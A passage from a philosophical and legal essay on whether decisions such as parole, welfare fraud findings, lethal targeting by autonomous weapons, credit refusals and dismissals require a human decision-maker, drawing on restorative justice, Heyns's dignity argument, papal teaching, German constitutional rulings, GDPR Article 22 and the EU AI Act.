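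Parents asked for their files to find out why officials had treated them as fraudsters, and some received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered each victim at least €30,000. The head of the court's administrative division also apologised for its part. A foundation that worked with affected parents later offered a route to further compensation, which began with the parent telling someone her whole story. This gives the parent back some control over which facts matter, an idea Christie would have recognised.

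The two scandals support part of the backward-looking argument. In both countries, money was not enough, and people also wanted acknowledgement from someone entitled to give it. But human officials and judges did much of the damage in the Netherlands, and victims in neither country needed to find the individual who had decided their case. The main complaint was about a policy, for which ministers and senior officials could answer.

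### Can an institution do the repairing?

Institutions can apologise, and sometimes do it well. When Kevin Rudd apologised in 2008 to the Aboriginal children whom Australian governments had taken from their families, he had not taken any of them himself. Many survivors valued the apology anyway, because he spoke for the state that had. An institution also outlasts its staff, has money, and can change its rules. A clerk who is sincerely sorry may be unable to compensate the woman with the false debt or change the rules.

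An institution cannot feel remorse, but it can send a person who does, and the Elmira case suggests that a meeting after the event may be enough. Nobody there thought that the vandals should have consulted the owners beforehand. Restorative practice therefore gives some support to letting a system make the first decision, as long as a person later meets anyone it has harmed. That person would need to understand why the system decided as it did, and have the power to reverse the decision and compensate people for its effects. Otherwise she could only console them, like the nurse with the widower.

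A meeting afterwards cannot repair every loss. The Dutch authorities placed more than a thousand children of affected parents in care, and a later apology could not give those families the years back. The case for having a person make the original decision is stronger where repair would come too late, as it would after a wrongful death. Even then, the restorative reason for involving a person beforehand is that she might prevent the harm, which is an argument about accuracy.

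Expecting forgiveness can also harm the person who was wronged. Tutu recalled a widow who told his commission that no government or commission could forgive her husband's killers, that only she could, and that she was not ready. Critics of the commission thought its atmosphere put pressure on people like her. Similar pressure could arise on a smaller scale in a benefits office, where a claimant who still depends on the agency may feel she has to be gracious to the official who apologises. Zehr says that restorative justice is not primarily about forgiveness, and that the choice to forgive belongs entirely to the victim. Some people would prefer a cheque and a corrected record to a meeting, so restorative traditions can justify at most a right to meet someone, which the person harmed is free to decline.

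### Mercy and the hope that people change

The forward-looking argument holds even if no one has made a mistake. Leo XIV writes in paragraphs 102–103 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that automated systems lack compassion, mercy, forgiveness and the hope that people can change. In note 125, he credits the words to a speech his predecessor gave to the Minerva Dialogues, a yearly meeting in Rome of technologists, philosophers and church representatives.

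In the original passage, from *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, Francis (2023) said that we cannot allow algorithms "to exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness" or the hope that people are able to change. He was telling people what not to permit, whereas Leo uses the words to describe machines. A legislature could comply with Francis's sentence by writing second chances into the rules that a program applies, but the program would still have no mercy in Leo's sense.

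Francis's position varied. In the same speech he asked only for caution about delegating judgments to algorithms. Two months earlier, as L'Osservatore Romano (2023) records, he had said it was not acceptable to let an algorithm decide an asylum seeker's life and future. He also said in March that a person's past behaviour should not be used to deny him the opportunity to change. Taken literally, this would stop human boards from considering a prisoner's record. He probably meant that the record should not decide the case by itself, as it can under the Louisiana law.

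One can argue from these remarks that a board member who hopes a prisoner will reform does more than predict his future, because her hope may help to bring about his reform. Whether he reoffends depends partly on what he decides to do after his release, and she can take him at his word and trust him a little further than his record supports. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argued in *Trust, Hope and Empowerment* (2008) that hopeful trust of this kind can encourage people to live up to it. If McGeer is right, a man released because his score was low lacks that encouragement.

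McGeer's argument is philosophical, and finding out how often this happens would take experiments. A prisoner might get the same encouragement from his sister or his probation officer. A judge who releases a man out of hope also risks other people's safety.

Jeffrie Murphy raised a harder problem in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton. If there is a good reason to be lenient with a prisoner, justice seems to require the same leniency for everyone like him, and we could write it into a rule. Without a good reason, leniency is arbitrary and unfair to those who don't get it. Murphy observed that a judge, unlike a creditor who forgives a debt, would be waiving claims that belong to the public. One can answer that some reasons come to light only when a prisoner speaks, and that no one drafting a rule could have listed them in advance. This answer supports leaving room for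 discretion, but it doesn't help a prisoner whom the law forbids anyone to release, since a human board could not show him mercy either.

American "clean slate" laws are a possible counterexample to the argument. A criminal record can keep someone from getting jobs and housing for decades. Most states let people ask a court to seal certain old records, but few do. In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5 per cent of eligible people in Michigan obtained relief within five years of qualifying. Those who did had low rates of later crime, and their wages rose by more than 20 per cent. The process involved forms, fees and a hearing, and many people probably never learned that they qualified.

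Pennsylvania passed the first clean slate law in 2018. Since June 2019, its computers have sealed court records of charges that ended without a conviction and of some minor offences followed by ten years without a serious new one. Nobody has to apply. The program sealed more than 30 million cases in the first year or so. It follows fixed rules about dates and types of offence, and uses no AI. No official considers whether a person has changed, but the person still gets a second chance, which they most likely would not have had under the old procedure.

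A restorative critic can rightly say that this isn't forgiveness, since nobody has told the woman she has changed, her victim has had no part in it, and her employer trusts her only because he doesn't know about her conviction. She may care more about the job, though. Pennsylvania's legislators showed their hope in people like her when they wrote the law, much as a Kantian lawmaker can show respect in advance. But their hope was mainly for people with minor offences. Someone with a graver conviction still has to persuade a judge or apply for a pardon, and it matters a good deal to him whether the person reading his petition believes people can change.

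## Why did autonomous weapons become the main test of these arguments?

The argument over human authority has centred on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. One reason is that a killing can't be undone, whereas a parole board can hear a prisoner again next year and a government can refund a false debt. Another is that the usual complaint about mistakes doesn't apply when a machine kills an enemy soldier who was a lawful target. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers because of their status, whatever they have or haven't done. Anyone who still objects to the machine's killing such a soldier must believe that it matters who made the decision, or whether anyone did.

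Autonomous weapons raise the same question as the two correct refusals of parole, but they are a practical matter rather than an invented example. According to *Robots and Respect*, armed services that once distanced themselves from such weapons now expect future wars to include them. Governments have discussed at the United Nations whether to ban the weapons.

### How dignity entered the debate

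The early objections to autonomous weapons were mostly about accuracy and blame. In September 2009 Robert Sparrow, the philosopher Peter Asaro and two colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called for talks on a ban. Asaro (2012) recalls in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that people then asked whether the weapons could obey the law of war and whether anyone could answer for the harm they did.

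The two most important rules here are distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Asaro argues that neither can be applied mechanically, like a rule of chess. For example, civilians lose protection when they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to do enough harm, it causes that harm directly, and its purpose is to help one side against the other. To apply these tests, someone has to understand what a particular person is doing and why.

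Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could one day apply the laws of war well enough from the question of whether a machine ought to make such decisions at all. He thinks it ought not, because the law requires more of combatants than the right result. They must also consider the loss of human life an attack will cause. He concludes that no one may delegate the start of lethal force to an automated process unless a human being determines that it is legitimate "in each and every case".

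This is a doubtful reading of existing law. The treaties' drafters assumed that soldiers would be human because there was no alternative, which doesn't show that they meant to exclude anything else. Asaro calls the requirement implicit and wants a new treaty to state it. He also says that similar moral arguments might apply outside war, to automated arrest, deportation, eviction and denial of healthcare, and that no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement for the people who administer justice. The argument is unlikely to succeed for decisions such as parole if it fails for killing.

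Arguments like Asaro's became more prominent as the technology improved. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) points out that an autonomous weapon might never be able to pick out individual fighters in a crowded city, but it is much easier to imagine one lawfully defending a ship against incoming strike aircraft. Someone who objects to these weapons only because they are inaccurate would have to accept the one on the ship.

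### Heyns and the argument from deliberation

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, put the argument to governments in a 2013 report. He wanted every state to suspend the testing, production and use of autonomous weapons until an international framework for them existed. That November the Holy See issued a statement on these weapons. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of fourteen scholars, have since cited it in an American court case. Some states later took up Heyns's reasoning in the UN weapons talks, according to *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog.

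The claim is that no one may kill a person unless a human being has deliberated on that killing. The fullest defence is in Heyns (2017), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a right not to be killed arbitrarily, and this right continues in war.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether force is really necessary in this particular case and has taken responsibility for using it.
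3. A machine cannot do this on our behalf, because it does not understand the value of a life or what it means to end one.
4. People cannot authorise a machine to kill without such deliberation either, because they have no right to kill that way themselves, and nobody can delegate a power he does not have.
5. A fully autonomous weapon therefore kills arbitrarily, even when its victim is a lawful target.

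The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Heyns defends by appealing to dignity. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights recognises dignity as a right, and the commission that oversees the Charter says the right to life protects a "dignified life", not just survival. A soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill has lost much of his protection but keeps his right to dignity. Heyns thinks a fully autonomous weapon violates this right by reducing the soldier to an object that has to be destroyed. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, similarly objects that these machines would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a human life. Both objections are similar to the Kantian one about recognition respect.

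Heyns also compares autonomous weapons with the mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers who accept capital punishment still object to a law that makes judges impose it on everyone who meets certain criteria, because the legislature has then decided in advance and in the abstract to kill people. A programmer who writes a targeting rule makes the same kind of decision. Heyns finds the same fault in a German law on shooting down hijacked airliners, which Germany's constitutional court struck down. A Kantian lawmaker may be able to respect prisoners in advance by writing a fair rule, but Heyns denies that this is enough when the rule decides who dies.

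### Bombs, mines and unseen targets

Bombs and landmines don't deliberate, and artillery crews seldom see the people they kill. Heyns himself notes that commanders may attack whole categories of people without identifying individuals. If dignity requires somebody to think about each victim, it seems to condemn much ordinary warfare along with autonomous weapons.

Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, accepts that these weapons offend dignity in several ways but concludes that they are not unique in this. She reviews Ozlem Ulgen's argument that autonomous weapons deny people's equality because their users face no physical risk, and that they can add to a target's suffering, since certain Hellfire missiles burn their victims' bodies. Both points apply equally when a human pilot fires the missile from a remotely controlled drone. Sharkey still thinks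 there are strong reasons for a ban, but she would also base it on the weapons' inability to follow the law of war and the danger that they will make wars more likely.

To justify a ban on grounds of dignity, supporters would need to identify a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always incompatible with dignity. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, they have struggled to agree on one. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus surveys the arguments from responsibility gaps, dignity and human agency, and finds that some fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones.

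The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Sharkey counts among the critics of the dignity argument, describes dignity in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016) as an open idea that allows even fierce opponents to express agreement. This openness was useful in 1948, when the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights needed wording that rival governments could accept. It is less useful in arms control, because two states could both affirm human dignity and still disagree about whether a particular missile violates it.

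Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that, although a bomb does not deliberate, the person who orders the strike can, and she knows roughly what it will hit. Mines are harder to defend in this way, because a mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after the soldier who laid it has gone home. Heyns accepts the comparison between mines and autonomous weapons. In the United Nations report, he says that machines should not have power over life and death because they lack morality and mortality, and that this was among the reasons for banning landmines. But elsewhere in the report he also links the mine ban to the duty not to use weapons with indiscriminate effects. That is probably the better explanation, since a mine cannot tell a child from a soldier, though an accurate autonomous weapon might be able to.

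Heyns answers the point about unseen targets by saying that someone must deliberate at some point in the process that leads to an attack, though not about every release of force. This standard allows the artillery, but also many autonomous weapons. Heyns imagines a military commander in a building with several civilians, where the law might permit an air strike that flattens the building. If a weapon could instead enter, identify the commander and kill only him, he thinks people could have meaningful control over it, because they chose the target and the weapon would strike soon afterwards in a confined space. He also suggests that writing the program might be enough human involvement, so long as people kept a real power to override the machine. That is hard to reconcile with his complaint that programmers decide to kill in advance.

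The argument would be more consistent if it were based on how much the person who authorised the attack knew about the killing that followed. An officer who sends a weapon into a known building to kill a named man in the next ten minutes has deliberated on that killing. If she releases the same weapon over a province for a month, to attack anyone who matches a description, she has deliberated only on a policy. Leveringhaus concludes that the problem with autonomous weapons at present is their unpredictability. On this version of the argument, unpredictability is an offence against dignity as well as a technical fault, because nobody can deliberate on a killing she cannot foresee.

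The argument then condemns certain ways of using a weapon, so a total ban needs further support. Heyns offers some by pointing out that armies could use landmines lawfully in a few places, but that the risk of abuse is high enough to justify banning them everywhere. This is a sensible reason for a ban, though it depends on how armies are likely to behave.

### Does it matter to the dead?

One common reply to Heyns is that the victim dies whether a person or a program makes the decision. The same missile may kill a soldier in either case, and he may never find out which of them chose to launch it.

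Heyns answers that we care how lives end. He cites the surgeon Atul Gawande's view that people understand a life as a story, in which the ending matters, and notes that the law of war protects even the dignity of corpses. He adds that knowing a machine might one day kill us affects the dignity of everyone in that position. These answers show that an ending can matter even to someone who doesn't experience it as worse, but not that being killed by an algorithm is worse than being killed by artillery. People who live near a war also already know that a stranger may kill them without warning.

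Heyns's argument about mercy is better. In December 1943 a German fighter pilot, Franz Stigler, came upon a badly damaged American bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns says that before a soldier kills, the killing has to be lawful and a human being has to think it warranted. A fully autonomous weapon removes the second condition, so some people whom a soldier would have spared will die. Heyns admits that most targets have no real chance of appealing to the person about to kill them, but he does not want the law to remove the possibility altogether.

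Soldiers also kill people they should have spared. The United Nations report acknowledges that robots would not normally act out of revenge, panic, anger or fear, and that they do not rape. Whether human discretion in war saves more people than it kills is an empirical question that one story about a German pilot cannot settle. Stigler mainly gave the bomber's crew their lives, though Heyns can still say that he also gave them something no machine could have given.

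### If the weapon would spare civilians

The United Nations report gives the example of a frightened soldier who meets someone who may be a civilian and may shoot at once. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it could move closer and fire only if the other person fired first. The report also mentions that some writers think armies might have a duty to use such robots if the robots followed the law better than people do. Heyns later concedes that a ban on full autonomy could lead to a very large number of deaths.

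Asaro replies that a machine good enough to replace a soldier's judgment could advise him instead. If it can tell civilians from fighters better than he can, he should have its help and still make the decision. This works well when there is time to deliberate, but not when a ship's crew has only seconds to react. According to the UN report, humans are already among the slowest parts of a modern army. An officer who hurriedly approves a long list of recommended targets may not be deliberating either.

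Heyns argues instead that human rights sometimes require us to accept danger. We forbid torturing a suspect even if it would reveal where a bomb is, and we limit mass surveillance even though it might stop a terrorist attack.

The comparison with torture is not very close, however. Nobody may torture a suspect, but an enemy soldier who is a lawful target may be killed anyway, and the dispute is only about how the other side decides to do it. Refusing the more accurate weapon also harms civilians, who have dignity too. A woman whose children would have survived a robot's attack could reasonably ask why an enemy soldier's claim to human deliberation counted for more than their lives. Heyns would say that the right to life protects a dignified life, not "bare life", but she may well reply that her children had to survive to have a dignified life.

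He has a stronger answer if one looks beyond a single battle. People who have fought in a war tell their children and grandchildren about the suffering it causes, and the leaders who founded the United Nations had lived through two world wars. If machines do the killing, fewer people may have this experience to pass on, and people may be less reluctant to fight. The UN report says that autonomous weapons might reduce deaths in each conflict but increase the total, because governments would go to war more readily. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that these weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, because killing becomes an authorised routine. It also criticises recent defences of the weapons as overly idealised.

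These predictions are plausible, but they are hard to test before the weapons are in wide use. They also replace the argument from dignity with one about how many people will die. The dignity argument is most persuasive when a human and a machine would kill the same people, and it becomes less persuasive the more civilians the machine would save.

### A papal prohibition

Leo XIV discusses weapons in paragraphs 197–200 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops quotes the central passage, from paragraph 198, on its page *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*. Leo writes that moral judgment is more than calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person. He concludes that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems".

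Conscience, responsibility and recognition match the three readings of the image of God as a capacity, an office and a relationship, respectively. Leo can therefore rely on all three, and non-Christians can accept at least the demand for recognition.

In the same paragraph, Leo accepts that people may instil values in AI, so his prohibition cannot be aimed only at ruthless machines. A weapon that never fired on the wounded would be better than one that did. But if judging requires conscience and personal responsibility, good behaviour alone would not make the weapon capable of judging.

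The words "otherwise irreversible" extend the rule beyond war, though it is unclear how far. A parole board can reverse a wrongful refusal by releasing the prisoner later, but he never gets the extra years back. The rule covers nearly every important decision about a person if any lost time counts as irreversible, but it excludes most public decisions if only death and permanent injury count.

Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) reports that Leo also said just war theory is "now outdated" because people have so often used it to justify any kind of war. This complicates the position of Catholics who had used that theory two months earlier to argue against autonomous weapons.

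### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists submitted a brief on 16 March 2026 supporting the AI company Anthropic in *Anthropic v. US Department of War*, a case before the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Anthropic had asked the court to review a notice that the department issued under a federal statute. Charles Camosy, Joseph Vukov, Brian Boyd and Brian Patrick Green wrote the brief's main argument. The fourteen signatories speak for themselves, not for the Church.

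According to the theologians' brief, the government wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". The company agreed to all but two uses, lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, because it said current AI systems are not reliable or controllable enough for either. The theologians also oppose such surveillance, because it treats people's relationships as sources of data and gives a remote authority power that belongs with families and local communities.

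They go further than Anthropic on autonomous weapons. They agree that the technology is unreliable, and contrast it with the standard of Waymo, which expects its self-driving cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. But they would reject even perfectly reliable autonomous weapons. For an act of war to be just, they say, a human being must make a particular judgment that the force is proportionate, and another about the safety of non-combatants. These judgments are acts of practical wisdom, not "mere pattern matching", so a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human oversight fails this requirement by definition.

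An argument that relies on a definition applies only to weapons that fit the definition. If a commander judges proportionality before she sends a weapon into a known building, as in Heyns's example, the theologians would have to say whether she has made the particular judgment they require. Leo's remark about just war probably weakens their argument less than it seems to. A person can reject the idea that any war is just and still hold that anyone who fights must judge each attack, although the argument then needs a basis other than the just war theory in the brief.

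The government's demand to be allowed all lawful uses also has a serious moral case behind it. In a democracy, voters can remove the politicians who command the armed forces, and courts can try soldiers who break the law, but voters cannot remove the directors of a software company. A supplier that can veto lawful uses takes some control over decisions about war away from the people who have to answer for them. Someone who thinks moral authority should stay with accountable human beings therefore has some reason to side with the department.

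"Lawful" use can still be restrained. A 2012 Defense Department directive required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Heyns praised it in his UN report as an important step by a country likely to build such weapons. A defender of the government could say that such rules are a better safeguard than a clause in a company's contract because officials can debate and revise them in public.

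On the other side, a government can revise its own directives whenever they become inconvenient. And if the Vatican is right that builders must answer for what their systems do, an engineer who believes her product will kill the wrong people remains responsible even if the buyer was elected. She can refuse to supply it, as other citizens may refuse to make weapons, and leave the government to look for another supplier. The theologians likewise describe Anthropic's limits as "caution, not defiance", and deny that the company threatens the safety of the American supply chain.

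If Asaro is right that the law of war already requires human judgment in every case, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "all lawful purposes" would exclude fully autonomous killing. The dispute matters because lawyers don't agree that he is right. It was still unresolved on 25 May 2026, when Gulf Today reported that Anthropic was in a legal battle with the US military. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the company, attended the presentation of Leo's encyclical.

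### The talks at the United Nations

A treaty could settle what the law leaves uncertain. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement restricting particular kinds of arms, have met to discuss autonomous weapons since 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. By 2018, 26 states supported a ban, according to Sharkey.

Much of the discussion concerns the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 proposed people should have over each individual attack. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has adopted the phrase, and Heyns thinks that a weapon under such control violates neither the right to life nor the right to dignity, though he admits that the phrase's meaning is very uncertain. Like dignity in Birnbacher's account, the phrase is open to different interpretations, which is why it attracts governments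 that agree on little else. A strict reading would rule out any weapon that searches for its own targets over a wide area, but a well-written program and a working override might satisfy the loosest reading that Heyns allows.

The Catholic position leaves less room for this. In June 2025 the American bishops called human control essential for "any weapon system". In February 2026, according to the theologians' brief, the Holy See renewed its call for a worldwide moratorium, nearly thirteen years after Heyns asked states to declare national ones. A moratorium would at least let governments stop before they agree on what counts as meaningful control.

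## Has the law turned dignity into a right to a human decision?

Heyns supports his case against autonomous weapons with a German ruling on hijacked airliners. Germany is a good place to look for a legal ban based on dignity because the first article of its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, declares human dignity inviolable. German courts read this to mean that no public benefit can outweigh dignity, and they can strike down a statute that violates it.

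### The object formula

In 1956 the legal scholar Günter Dürig proposed a test, the "object formula", which adapts Kant's formula of humanity for use in court. Under this test, the state violates dignity when it degrades a person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the idea to data in 1969, when it said the state may not register and catalogue people's whole personalities as if they were things. It still upheld the survey at issue, which asked households about holiday trips. A year later the court admitted that the formula gives only general guidance, since the law often makes people submit regardless of their interests.

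The best-known application concerns the Aviation Security Act, which let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared this power void on two grounds. The federal parliament had no competence to create it, and using it would violate the dignity of the passengers and crew. They can do nothing about their situation, and a state that shoots them down kills them as a means of saving people on the ground.

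The judges rejected several defences of the law. They answered the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway by saying that the constitution protects a life however little of it is left, and that people on the ground can seldom be sure what is happening on board. They called the idea that passengers consent by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". They accepted that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but said it may use only constitutional means.

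When the attackers are the only people on board, shooting the plane down does not violate their dignity. They started the attack and can stop it by turning away, so the state treats them as responsible subjects when it holds them to the consequences. The court's distinction depends largely on whether people have any influence over what happens to them. Calvin Alexander had little influence over his risk score either, though far less was at stake.

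The ruling does not create a right to a human decision, because the Act already provided for one. Heyns likens the Act to a mandatory death sentence, but it let a minister consider each plane rather than ordering deaths in advance. The court objected to what the minister was allowed to decide. An automated air defence system that never fired on passengers would therefore comply with the ruling better than a minister who ordered their plane shot down.

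The court left open whether someone who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime. This matters for machines because a person might do in an emergency what no law may authorise and be judged for it later, while a program must be given its instructions beforehand.

### Cars that may not choose between lives

The German transport ministry faced this problem when it appointed a commission on self-driving cars. Its chairman was Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). The commission's report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules, which put human life above property. According to iMOVE Australia's summary, they also forbid distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable.

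The commission also held that no choice between one life and another can be programmed beyond ethical doubt. Under German law, a driver who swerves and kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find that she was not to blame because of the emergency she faced. An engineer who programs a car in advance faces no such emergency and so cannot be excused on that ground. The commission thought that a court's judgment about a particular emergency, made afterwards, could not be turned into general instructions.

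This is close to saying that a human being may do what a machine may not. But the commission accepted that a program may aim to reduce the total number of injuries. It considered this compatible with dignity because such a program lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in the accident. It also thought that if automated cars prevented enough harm, there could be a moral duty to introduce them. On this view, dignity limits how designers may program a car but still allows them to let it drive. In 2021 Germany wrote the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics into its road traffic law.

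### From French files to Article 22

The rule against automated decisions has a different origin. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French government plan to link the state's files on its citizens. The first article of the resulting data protection law of January 1978 requires that computing serve every citizen and not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. The second article barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on automated processing that profiled his personality. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as their only basis for a decision. France has kept the rule for courts. On its face, it would stop a French judge from refusing parole because of a score like Louisiana's, even if she also considered everything else in the file.

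The European Commission took up the weaker version when it drafted a data protection directive. In 1990 it explained that people have an interest in taking part in important decisions about them, and that they lose the chance to do so if an institution looks only at their "data shadow". Two years later it added that a computer's output seems so objective that an official may give it too much weight, "abdicating his own responsibilities". Both reasons have some force even when the computer is right. The first resembles the prisoner's interest in a hearing in *Osborn*, and the second is close to Susienka's complaint about people who pass on a system's output.

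The directive of 1995 gave way to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision if:

- it rests solely on automated processing, including profiling, and
- it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on contract or consent, whoever uses the system must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

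Article 22 still applies to a decision if a person's signature on it is only a token gesture. Under guidelines adopted by Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

These exceptions are hard to reconcile with dignity as German courts understand it. In 1981 Germany's highest administrative court held that the consent of women who performed in peep shows did not make the shows compatible with dignity. If an automated refusal of credit treated the applicant as an object, the applicant's consent should not make it compatible with dignity either. Article 22 reads more like a protection against the powerful institutions that hold our data, and we can give up that protection in exchange for something we want.

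Parole falls under a separate EU directive on criminal justice. The directive bans solely automated decisions that seriously affect people unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. An EU country could therefore let an AI system refuse parole by letter to the prisoner in our example, as long as its law allowed this and he could ask for a person to step in.

### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

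The word "solely" left an obvious loophole, which the EU's Court of Justice narrowed in December 2023. A bank had turned down a loan applicant after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had reached the score, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had trouble getting an explanation, because the bank made the decision but could not explain the score, and the agency, which knew how the score worked, claimed not to decide. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

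Under this reasoning, as under the idea of delegation, the formal division of labour does not determine who made the decision. Louisiana's risk score had therefore arguably already made the decision for board members who always followed it.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what a person can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

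The explanation is meant to let her contest the decision. It gives her part of what Kantians want for the prisoner, namely reasons he can examine and dispute. But a program could write the explanation, and the judgment does not require that anyone had those reasons in mind when the company turned her down.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would set out when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to face them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, its policy officer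 Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warned that automation could become lawful simply because a business had designed its service around it.

The member states seem to have resisted the change. Their first compromise text had dropped it by March 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed a negotiating position on 21 October. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no GDPR amendment to Article 22 in that position, although this short summary may be incomplete. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the European Parliament has yet to settle its position and faces more than 1,000 amendments. The existing Article 22 remains in force until Parliament and the member states agree.

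A right to contest decisions also depends on getting evidence. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute, which applied the Commission's proposals to four past disputes. In one, six Uber drivers had used their right to see their data to learn how the platform's systems treated them. The researchers argue that under the proposals an employer could more easily refuse such requests by saying that the worker really wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Article 22 might then be harder to use even if its text stayed the same.

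### Oversight in the AI Act and international texts

Unlike Article 22, the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems, and it does not require a person to make each decision. Under Article 14, the makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

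The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Dignity is one of those rights, but most of the article could be read as a set of safety rules. If a system never went wrong, its overseers would have little to do. The preamble goes further on courts, saying that AI may support judges but not replace them, because the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". That statement would still make sense if the AI were always right, but a preamble guides interpretation and does not itself create duties.

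The Act also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. According to the preamble, people should be judged on their actual behaviour, which is close to Duff's point about respecting a free agent. This ban has applied since February 2025. The oversight duty was due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported in April that both the Council and the Parliament wanted these dates.

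The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 7 obliges the parties to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of an AI system. The official commentary warns against reducing people to "mere data points", which clearly draws on the object formula. But the convention lets governments choose the measures and does not require a human to make any particular kind of decision. It binds only the states that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members.

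UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 countries adopted in November 2021, is bolder but not binding. It says that people may choose to cede control to AI in limited contexts, but that a system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. It also says that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI, and that a human should have the final say where a decision would be hard to reverse. Pope Leo's encyclical sets a similar limit. The recommendation also lets governments assign responsibility to "existing legal entities", so a company could be responsible for a decision even if no individual had accepted responsibility for it.

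### Dismissal by software

There are also reasons specific to employment law for requiring human involvement. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and applied Article 22 of the GDPR.

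A 2026 California law forbids employers from firing someone based solely on an AI system's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025 because he thought its notice requirements would apply to even harmless tools.

Workers depend on their wages and usually have less power than their employers. That is enough to explain a law against firing by software alone, even without a theory of the person. But the protection is odd, because most private employees in California work at will, and a manager may dismiss them for almost any reason, or none. A driver whom software alone cannot fire may still be fired by a supervisor who dislikes him. A requirement of good cause would do far more to prevent mistaken dismissals, so the law makes better sense if there is also value in having someone who could hear the driver's side and hesitate, which is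 the care ethicist's point about distance.

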